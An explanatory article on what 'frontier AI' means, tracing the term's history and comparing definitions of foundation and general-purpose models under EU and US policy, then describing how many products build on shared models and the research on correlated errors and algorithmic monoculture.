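# What "frontier AI" means: general-purpose models defined by comparison with the state of the art

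## Where the term "frontier AI" came from and what it says

"Frontier AI" is the common name for general-purpose AI models that are the best, or close to the best, at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund, uses the phrase for general-purpose models that "constitute the state of the art", and expects the set to change as the field progresses. Developers use the phrase in their safety policies, the British government set up a task force and held a summit on frontier AI, and legislators have written the phrase into statutes since 2025. A model can leave the category without changing, because membership depends on how it compares with other models.

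A model's rank can fall without the model changing, as happened with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, the company behind Facebook. Meta released it on 23 July 2024 and, in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". *Llama 3.1-405B*, from the research group Epoch AI, ranks it second in capability among the 67 models tracked at its release. By early December 2026 it was 169th of 248, tied with three others. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, so a copy saved in July 2024 is still the same model today. Its rank fell because other developers released better models.

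### Models, training compute and benchmarks

In AI, a model is a very large mathematical function that a computer runs. A user puts in text or an image, and the function returns an output. A language model returns text, one piece at a time. The output depends on the model's parameters (also called weights), which are adjustable numbers inside the function. Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters.

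Those numbers, the model's parameters, are set by training rather than by hand. A computer feeds the model a passage of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Meta ran this process on more than 15 trillion tokens, using over 16,000 specialised chips, then trained the model further on examples of good answers.

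Training compute is the total number of calculations in that process. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The standard estimate, which *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies to a dozen models, is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections. For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts the training budget at 3.8 × 10^25; the true token count was a little above 15 trillion, which accounts for the gap.

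10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10^25 FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Meta's model took about 120 times as much. Models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute to train them, so some laws use compute as a stand-in for capability.

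A benchmark measures capability more directly, by scoring every model on the same set of tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Llama 3.1 405B answers 51% correctly, while the best score that Epoch AI lists is 97%. On MMLU, an older and broader test of knowledge, the corresponding scores are 85% and 88%. MMLU shows little of the progress made since July 2024 because models were already close to the maximum score by then.

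Epoch AI therefore ranks models by a capability index, a single score that it computes from many benchmarks to compare models over periods longer than one benchmark stays useful. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128. An Anthropic model released a month earlier scores 130, so Meta had good reason to call its model "frontier" at the time. The best score is now 173.

### From "foundation model" to "frontier AI"

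In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University gave the name "foundation model" to models that one organisation trains and many others adapt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defined the term as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One example was GPT-3, which could attempt a new task from a plain written description, though nobody had specifically trained it to do so. The researchers rejected the name "general-purpose model" because they thought it hid the fact that these models were unfinished and needed adapting. They considered "language model" too narrow because the same methods worked on images and protein sequences. Their definition does not rank models against one another, so BERT, a 2018 Google model that was among their examples, still fits it.

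"Frontier" had been used as an adjective for advanced technology for decades. Brigitte Nerlich, in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), found a 1955 example about guided missiles in the Oxford English Dictionary, then searched a news database and a database of academic articles for "frontier AI". The first clear uses she found date from 2018. China Daily reported a minister's plan to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues", and CIO Magazine wrote of China's lead in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The earliest academic article she found was a 2019 paper on medicine by Chinese authors. Nerlich only skimmed the results and called for more research, so older uses may well exist. In the passages she quotes, "frontier" describes leading-edge research or technology rather than a particular set of models.

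That step came in policy papers in 2023. In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or weapons design. They expected the risk to concentrate in the newest and strongest models, so they needed a name for those. They "loosely" defined the frontier by comparison with the most capable existing models, and required that a frontier model differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Strength mattered because a more capable model creates more opportunities for harm, and novelty mattered because researchers understand a new kind of model less well.

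About six weeks later, on 6 July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined "frontier AI" differently, as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition is based on possible danger, although the paper suggested looking for such models among those that advance the state of the art. It also acknowledged that its wording was too imprecise for regulation. The 2023 forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* pointed out that a future model that is powerful by today's standards, but unremarkable when it appears, would presumably satisfy the July definition without being at the cutting edge.

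That autumn, Jack Stilgoe and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed about who coined the phrase. Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had, and complained that the British government was letting the industry set the agenda for its summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, whose authors came mostly from outside OpenAI, and that he understood the term to be older. Making Science Public records the exchange. The documents support Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. Only four of the July paper's 24 authors list OpenAI among their affiliations, and the May paper, with a lead author from Google DeepMind, had already defined the frontier. Stilgoe's complaint about agenda-setting does not depend on who coined the term, though, and the companies did adopt it quickly.

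On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Only organisations that developed and deployed such models could join the Forum. The online forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* observed that industry seemed to have converged on the term, and that people who used it might seem friendlier to industry as a result. It also noted that "frontier" suggests discovery and has been well received in Washington since Kennedy's "New Frontier", but that one person the author consulted connected the word with American expansion and colonialism.

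On 7 September 2023, the UK government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had set up the taskforce with an initial £100 million, as it announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for the new name. It said that a system approaching human skill at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that one better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament also linked the new name to the job of evaluating risk at the frontier.

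The summit followed at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration (Whittaker, *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*). They agreed that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, which they described as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The passage, quoted in full in the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. Frontier models are usually required to be general-purpose, so this exception shows how strongly concern about danger influenced the definition. On the second day, technology secretary Donelan told a parliamentary committee that the task force would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (*UK Frontier AI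 Taskforce Update*, 2023).

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023, later revised) takes its definition from that document, which defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Under this definition a model only has to match the most advanced models, whereas the Forum's first definition required it to surpass every existing model.

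Lawmakers were slower to adopt the phrase. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, collects the alternatives they used first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act has a category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, had "Frontier" in its title but used the term "covered models" for the models it would have regulated. These labels address the same concern but don't mean the same thing. The phrase began to appear in statutes in 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act was among the first to use it.

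### Neighbouring terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that covers 101 definitions of 69 terms, notes that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. Schuett distinguishes the main terms by what each emphasises, and his distinctions fit the original documents well.

- A **foundation model** is a model trained on broad data that others can adapt and build on; the term describes its place in a supply chain and implies no rank.
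- A **general-purpose AI model** is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, however far it may trail the leaders.
- **Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is AI that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, so the yardstick is people, whereas the yardstick for frontier AI is other models.

"Frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI" overlap so heavily that many writers use them as synonyms. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately avoided "general-purpose AI" because the drafters of the EU's AI Act were already using it, and they described frontier AI as a narrower class within that category. Researchers disagree about whether the leading models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some doubt that anyone will ever build it. People can identify frontier models without settling that debate, because there is a best general-purpose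 model at every date, whatever its abilities.

The usual definition of frontier AI requires a model to be general-purpose and to compare well with the state of the art, and a model can meet one condition without the other. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that researchers used to look for toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, but it isn't frontier AI under their definition because it does only one kind of work. Llama 3.1 405B is general-purpose and can still write, translate and program as it did in July 2024, but it no longer meets the second condition because well over a hundred models now do better.

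## What makes a model general-purpose rather than narrow

A narrow system usually learns from examples that people have labelled for one task. To build a program that recognises skin cancer, for instance, a developer collects photographs of moles, asks doctors to mark each one as cancerous or harmless, and adjusts the program's parameters until its answers closely match the doctors'. The program can return only those two labels. It can't describe the photograph or draft a letter to the patient, because it wasn't trained to do either. Labelling is also expensive, and Bommasani and colleagues describe the cost as a practical limit on the benefits of training on labelled data.

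A general-purpose model gets most of its training from data that nobody has labelled. In self-supervision, the computer hides part of the data and uses the hidden part as the correct answer. Google's BERT learned by filling in missing words, and Llama 3.1 405B learned by predicting the next token. Predicting a broad collection of text involves many tasks. If a page prints an English sentence and then its French translation, a model that can translate will predict the French words better. A model that can multiply will better predict what follows "17 × 6 =". Training strengthens whatever improves the predictions, so training on enough varied text produces many abilities.

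A developer can then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. With a large enough model, such as GPT-3, a user can often skip that step and describe the task instead. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody had anticipated this ability, and they attribute it to scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had 1.5 billion. Developers now also train their models on specific skills such as programming, so not every ability of a current model is a by-product of prediction.

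Definitions of general-purpose models refer to the range of tasks a model can do as well as to how it was trained, because the training method doesn't determine whether a system is narrow. A chess program, for example, can learn without labels by playing against itself and still do nothing except play chess.

### Two definitions, clause by clause

The 2021 Stanford definition of a foundation model sets two conditions. First, the model must be "trained on broad data", which excludes the skin-cancer program, although Bommasani and colleagues give no measure of breadth. A remark in brackets, "generally using self-supervision at scale", describes the usual training method but doesn't require it. Second, people must be able to adapt the model "to a wide range of downstream tasks", meaning tasks that come after the original training. A model can meet this condition even if it does none of those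 tasks well when its developer releases it. A later version of the definition, in Stanford HAI's *What are Foundation Models?*, adds that the models are "large-scale" but gives no number.

The European Union needed a definition for legal use, because companies that offer general-purpose models have duties under its AI Act. Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model in these steps:

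- Training "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" is an example and not a condition, because the words "including where" introduce it.
- The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".
- The way the company supplies the model makes no difference. It can offer a download, sell access online or build the model into an app.
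- Other developers must be able to integrate the model into a variety of systems or applications.
- Models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market are exempt.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission, focuses on the requirements in the second step. It treats the research exemption as a purely legal matter and assumes for simplicity that a model with enough generality and competence is a general-purpose model.

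The European definition requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks "competently", while the Stanford definition also includes models that developers could adapt to such tasks. BERT meets the Stanford definition because developers can fine-tune it for many jobs. Before fine-tuning, it mainly fills in missing words, so it would probably not meet the European definition in Article 3(63).

Neither definition specifies how wide a "wide range" is. The AI Act's recitals, introductory passages that explain how to read the law, give some guidance. Recital 98 suggests that a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, as a typical example.

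### The European Commission's test

A developer still has to decide whether a particular model qualifies. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which the EU's executive body published on 18 July 2025. The Commission concluded that it couldn't draw up a precise list of the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform, so it chose an "indicative criterion" that developers can check more easily. A model meets it if

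- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission favoured language because models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It also included image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of content, though it acknowledged that their range is typically narrower.

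The 10^23 figure comes from the billion parameters in recital 98. By the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 400 times as large. The Commission compared the figure with eight widely used models, which it did not name, and estimated their training compute at between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

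The two measures can give different results. The largest of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the compute threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The smallest has 600 million parameters, too few to meet the threshold in recital 98, but it is above the compute threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The Commission's draft proposed a lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The Commission raised it after deciding that its reference models below 10^23 FLOP were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

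The criterion still covers far more models than those at the frontier. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute and another 126 that might have. GPT-3, released in 2020, used about three times the required compute, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 380 times the required amount.

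The criterion is also "not an absolute rule", in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model that meets it can still be too narrow to count, and a model that fails it can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines include ten worked examples, one in scope and nine out of scope:

| Example | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
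| Text model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No, too little compute | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Generating speech from text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Generating music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | No |
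| Generating sound effects and some poor-quality speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong type of output | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No, wrong type of output | No |

Suppose a company spends 10^24 FLOP training a model to transcribe speech. The model meets the criterion because it outputs text and its training used ten times the required compute. But if it can't also summarise a meeting it has transcribed, translate the discussion or answer a question about it, it is not a general-purpose model. That would be true even if it transcribed every language without mistakes. It could count as general-purpose if the company extended the training so that it could also hold a conversation and write reports.

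Six of the nine models that the Commission rules out meet the criterion and fail only because they can do just a narrow set of tasks. The criterion was supposed to make it easier to judge whether a model is that narrow. The Commission also applies its wording loosely. The criterion refers to generating images from text, but the Commission treats a model that increases the resolution of existing images as meeting it. For an ordinary language model, compute and output type give a quick and usually correct answer, but a developer with a large specialised model still has to argue from Article 3(63) itself.

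The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It has also said it may take benchmarks into account in future.

The compute threshold was still 10^23 on 30 July 2026, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown. The bulletin dates the guidelines to 2026, but this appears to be a mistake about the 2025 text, not evidence of a new version. It also describes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, and mentions no change to Article 3(63).

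### Generality and capability are separate

Generality is the range of tasks a model can do, and capability is how well it does them. A model can be general without being very capable, or the reverse. The 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's annex meets the criterion for a general-purpose model, but it was trained with roughly 1/300 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and is unlikely to rival the best models. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, is highly capable but narrow. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a paragraph. It far outperformed its rivals in an international contest in 2020, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

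Burden and colleagues propose a way to measure both properties. From a list of 14 cognitive abilities, they select the four they consider most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Their test uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written scoring rules to rate how much each question demands of each ability. The model under test then answers the questions, and its score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These separate scores show differences between abilities that an ordinary benchmark average would hide.

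Judging generality then requires combining the scores, and the choice of average affects the result. Suppose a specialist model scores 9, 1, 1 and 1 on the four abilities, while an all-rounder scores 3 on each. The ordinary average is 3 for both. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is 3 for the all-rounder but about 1.7 for the specialist. The harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, gives the specialist about 1.3. The ordinary average is a poor measure of generality because it lets great strength in one area make up for weakness everywhere else. Burden and colleagues compare all three averages but don't recommend one or set a pass mark.

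The result also depends on what counts as a task. A weather model forecasts wind, rain and temperature, which could be three tasks or one. Burden and colleagues point out that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A handful of tasks may be enough if each is a broad area of ability, but many more would be needed if each is a specific type of problem. The Commission treats weather modelling as a narrow set of tasks, and most people would probably agree, but Article 3(63) contains no rule for dividing up tasks.

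The usual definition of frontier AI requires a model to be both general-purpose and close to the state of the art, so a narrow system doesn't qualify even if, like the strongest chess program, it is the best in the world at its task.

### Dangerous narrow systems

Models that work with biological sequences are harder to classify. DNA and proteins can be written as strings of letters, so developers can train a model on them by self-supervision, as they do with text. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, was trained on billions of proteins and can generate new ones. Researchers can adapt it to many problems in biology, so it arguably fits the Stanford definition of a foundation model. Its largest version took about 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's threshold, but it falls outside the Commission's general-purpose category, like the chess and weather models, because it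 generates proteins rather than language, images or video.

The US government took a different approach to these models in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order's main definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. But for reporting to the government, the order used a temporary definition based on compute, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes this definition. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. ESM3 was well above the biological threshold, though it would have been well below the general one.

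The order's biological threshold did not require generality, so a model that could do nothing outside biology could still count as a "dual-use foundation model" for reporting purposes, even if it failed the order's main definition. The threshold was 10^23, the same figure the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general, but the order used it to include models that might be specialised. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

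The Bletchley Declaration also included narrow systems among its concerns, using the phrase "relevant specific narrow AI", but it set no compute threshold and gave no test for which systems are relevant. The phrase would not help a regulator decide whether the declaration covers a particular protein model.

A more recent proposal explicitly excludes single-task systems. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states. The bill would let people sue the developers of frontier models as they would sue the manufacturer of a defective product. To qualify as a frontier model, a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning. It must also be capable of causing death, serious injury,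 severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control.

The two-domain requirement is easy to meet, and a chess program arguably meets it by combining analysis with planning. The bill separately excludes any model that a developer designs and deploys "exclusively for a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment", even if the task is dangerous.

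One objection to requiring generality is that a narrow system, such as the drug-discovery system that identified known chemical weapons, can do as much harm as a general one. If a frontier category is meant to protect the public, leaving out such a system because it is narrow seems arbitrary.

A category for general-purpose models doesn't have to cover every dangerous system. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, but note that rules outside general-purpose AI regulation partly address them. The EU, for example, has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These rules apply from December 2027 and can cover a narrow program that ranks job applicants. The Future of Life Institute's bill also preserves existing claims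 for negligence and defective products.

Treating the two kinds of system separately is also useful in practice. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the social effects of a specific system with specific users are easier to reason about than those of a foundation model that others could adapt in unforeseen ways. Regulators can write rules for hiring software because they know what it does, but they can't list the future uses of a general-purpose model. It therefore makes sense to attach some duties to the model itself.

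This answer is convincing only where another rule exists. A system that searches for toxic molecules doesn't fit any of the high-risk uses that Mayer Brown lists, such as biometrics, education and border management. Executive Order 14110 addressed one such gap by giving biological models their own compute threshold, but that threshold disappeared when the order was revoked.

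## How one general-purpose model supports many applications

Many people use a general-purpose model through a product made by a downstream developer, an organization that builds on a model someone else trained. For example, a hospital, or a software firm working for it, might build software that uses such a model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a hospital stay.

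A downstream developer, such as a hospital, first needs access to a model. It can pay by the token to use one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on computers that its maker or a cloud company runs, and the hospital's software sends it text over the internet. Or the hospital can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. One such model, Llama 3.1 405B, takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter.

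Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, can reduce that to about 200 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Downstream developers often get such versions from intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

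The model can already write a letter, but it has no information about this hospital. The simplest remedy is for the software to send standing instructions with every request, such as to write in plain English, list the drugs first and never guess a dose. The developer can also fine-tune the model on old letters so that it picks up the house style. Or the developer can connect the hospital's data, so that the software finds the relevant parts of a patient's record and adds them to the request, and give the model tools, such as a drug database that it queries by producing a command for the software to carry out.

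When a doctor asks for a draft letter, the software looks up the patient's record, combines it with the instructions and sends both to the model, which returns a letter. The software checks that every drug in the letter also appears in the record, and the doctor corrects and signs the letter. With different instructions and data, the same model could answer a bank's customers or summarise contracts for a law firm.

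### Who trains, tests and repairs the system

A bank that wants to sort customer complaints by urgency could commission a narrow system trained on complaints its staff have labelled, or it could build on a general-purpose model.

| | Narrow system | Product on a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The supplier trains it on the bank's labelled complaints | The model's maker trains it for no particular customer, and the bank adapts it |
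| Testing | The supplier and the bank test one task | The maker tests general abilities and risks, and the bank tests the sorting of complaints |
| Repair | The supplier adds examples and retrains | The bank can change its own instructions, data and checks, but may depend on the maker for changes to the model |
| Next task | A new project with new labels | Often just new instructions and tests |

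If the narrow system keeps marking complaints in Welsh as minor, the supplier can add Welsh examples and retrain it. A bank that uses a general-purpose model through an API can tell it to take special care with Welsh, or translate the complaints first. If that fails and the maker offers no fine-tuning, the bank has to wait for a better version or switch to another model. A bank that has downloaded the model's weights can retrain the model itself, but it rarely has the original training data and may not find the cause.

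Testing is also harder to organise, because the maker can't test every use customers will think of and the bank can't see how the maker trained the model. The bank therefore has to test its own product thoroughly, even if the maker has tested the model well.

### What the products have in common

A shared model is attractive mainly because many users can split the cost of training it. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to read a 1,000-token complaint. Training it took as much computation as reading 47 billion such complaints, so no bank would pay to train a model like this just to sort its post.

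When the maker of a general-purpose model releases a better version, every product that uses the model's API can switch to it without collecting new data. But instructions that worked with the old version may work less well with the new one, so a careful developer will repeat its tests.

A fault in a shared model can also spread to the products built on it. If the model misreads a common way of writing dates, products for hospitals, banks and law firms can all make the same error. An outage at the model's maker stops every product that has no substitute. Access can also end for political reasons. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026. A foreign product that relied on Fable 5 alone would have had to stop or find a replacement. Downloaded weights protect a product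 from outages and withdrawals, but the product doesn't receive repairs automatically.

### Do shared models produce shared mistakes?

Researchers call many decision-makers' reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture." The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

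In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can use. The algorithm is more accurate than the humans, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm and it has ranked someone wrongly, the second firm has no independent ranking to correct the mistake.

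The proof depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms relied on human judgment.

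In a small example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 20, 10 and 0. Errors in ranking the candidates follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings further from the true order are less likely. If human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, both firms should choose the algorithm. Their two hires are then worth a combined 24.7 on average, compared with 24.8 if both firms had used human evaluators. The loss is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would produce a gain instead.

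*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. Whether the same holds in other models of monoculture is still an open question.

Average quality can hide how systems treat an individual applicant. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often several systems all fail the same individual. Its score is that rate divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would leave 1% of people failed by both. If the actual share is 3%, the score is 3.

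The first test of shared training data used credit records and US census data. Models trained on exactly the same examples generally, but not always, failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Comparing average accuracy would not have revealed this, because the two groups of models had nearly identical error rates.

Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some used CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and others learned from the celebrity photographs alone. The systems without CLIP failed on the same people more often, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data may have kept the systems built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

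The number of shared failures also depended on the method of adaptation. Leaving CLIP unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its output led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the whole model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model, in four text-sorting tasks. BitFit, a lighter method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, produced about as few shared failures as full fine-tuning. Adaptation can therefore make a product less dependent on the quirks of its base model, even when it changes very little of that model. However, these were small models doing simple sorting tasks, and many current products adapt their base model through instructions alone.

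Using different models should also help, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. Pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

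Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably give the same wrong answer more often than chance. But on the larger set of models, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and having the same architecture, or basic design, with about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for developer and architecture. A bank that checks one leading model against another from a rival company therefore gets a less independent second opinion than it might expect.

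Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which language models rated real CVs and each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 different language models ranked the applicants, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

The results were less worrying once the simulation let firms fill their vacancies and applicants choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs higher on their lists when every firm used the same model, because those with one offer tended to have several. In the markets that used language models, employers did worst with a single shared model and best when each used one of the latest models from five companies. Those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but the models were also more accurate,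 and accuracy mattered more than diversity in this simulation.

### How many products depend on a few models

Public data on how one model supports many applications come mainly from open-weight models, because Hugging Face records which model a new one derives from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the site, traces family trees with many generations of derivatives, which are fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions of other models. A derivative shows which model its developer chose to build on, but it isn't necessarily a product.

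Most new derivatives of open language models are now built on one family, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted only derivatives with more than five downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026.

The totals depend on the counting method. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Rai. A looser definition may explain part of the gap. For mid-2025, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counts over 113,000 models with Qwen as their base, but over 200,000 that carry a Qwen label.

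Competition has already replaced one leader with another. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of new derivatives reached 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Downloads have shifted in a similar way over a longer period and across all kinds of model. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers and small developers adapted image generators. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 with the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, though the two together still had only 14% of recent downloads.

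Developers can switch to a new base model within a couple of years, which limits any one supplier's power. That is too slow to help much when a product's model suddenly fails. Models already built on an older base also keep it when new projects choose another, so a flaw in an early Llama model can persist in its derivatives after Meta loses its lead in supplying base models.

These figures leave out most commercial use. Open models account for 20% of usage by tokens and 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Closed models account for the rest, and their makers know how many products depend on them but don't have to register each product on a public site.

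### How EU law divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from the systems that companies build with it. If one company supplies a model and another puts it into a product for the European market, the first has the duties for the model and the second has those for the product. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, if the supplier has explicitly excluded the EU market, the company that brings the model into the EU anyway takes on the model duties too.

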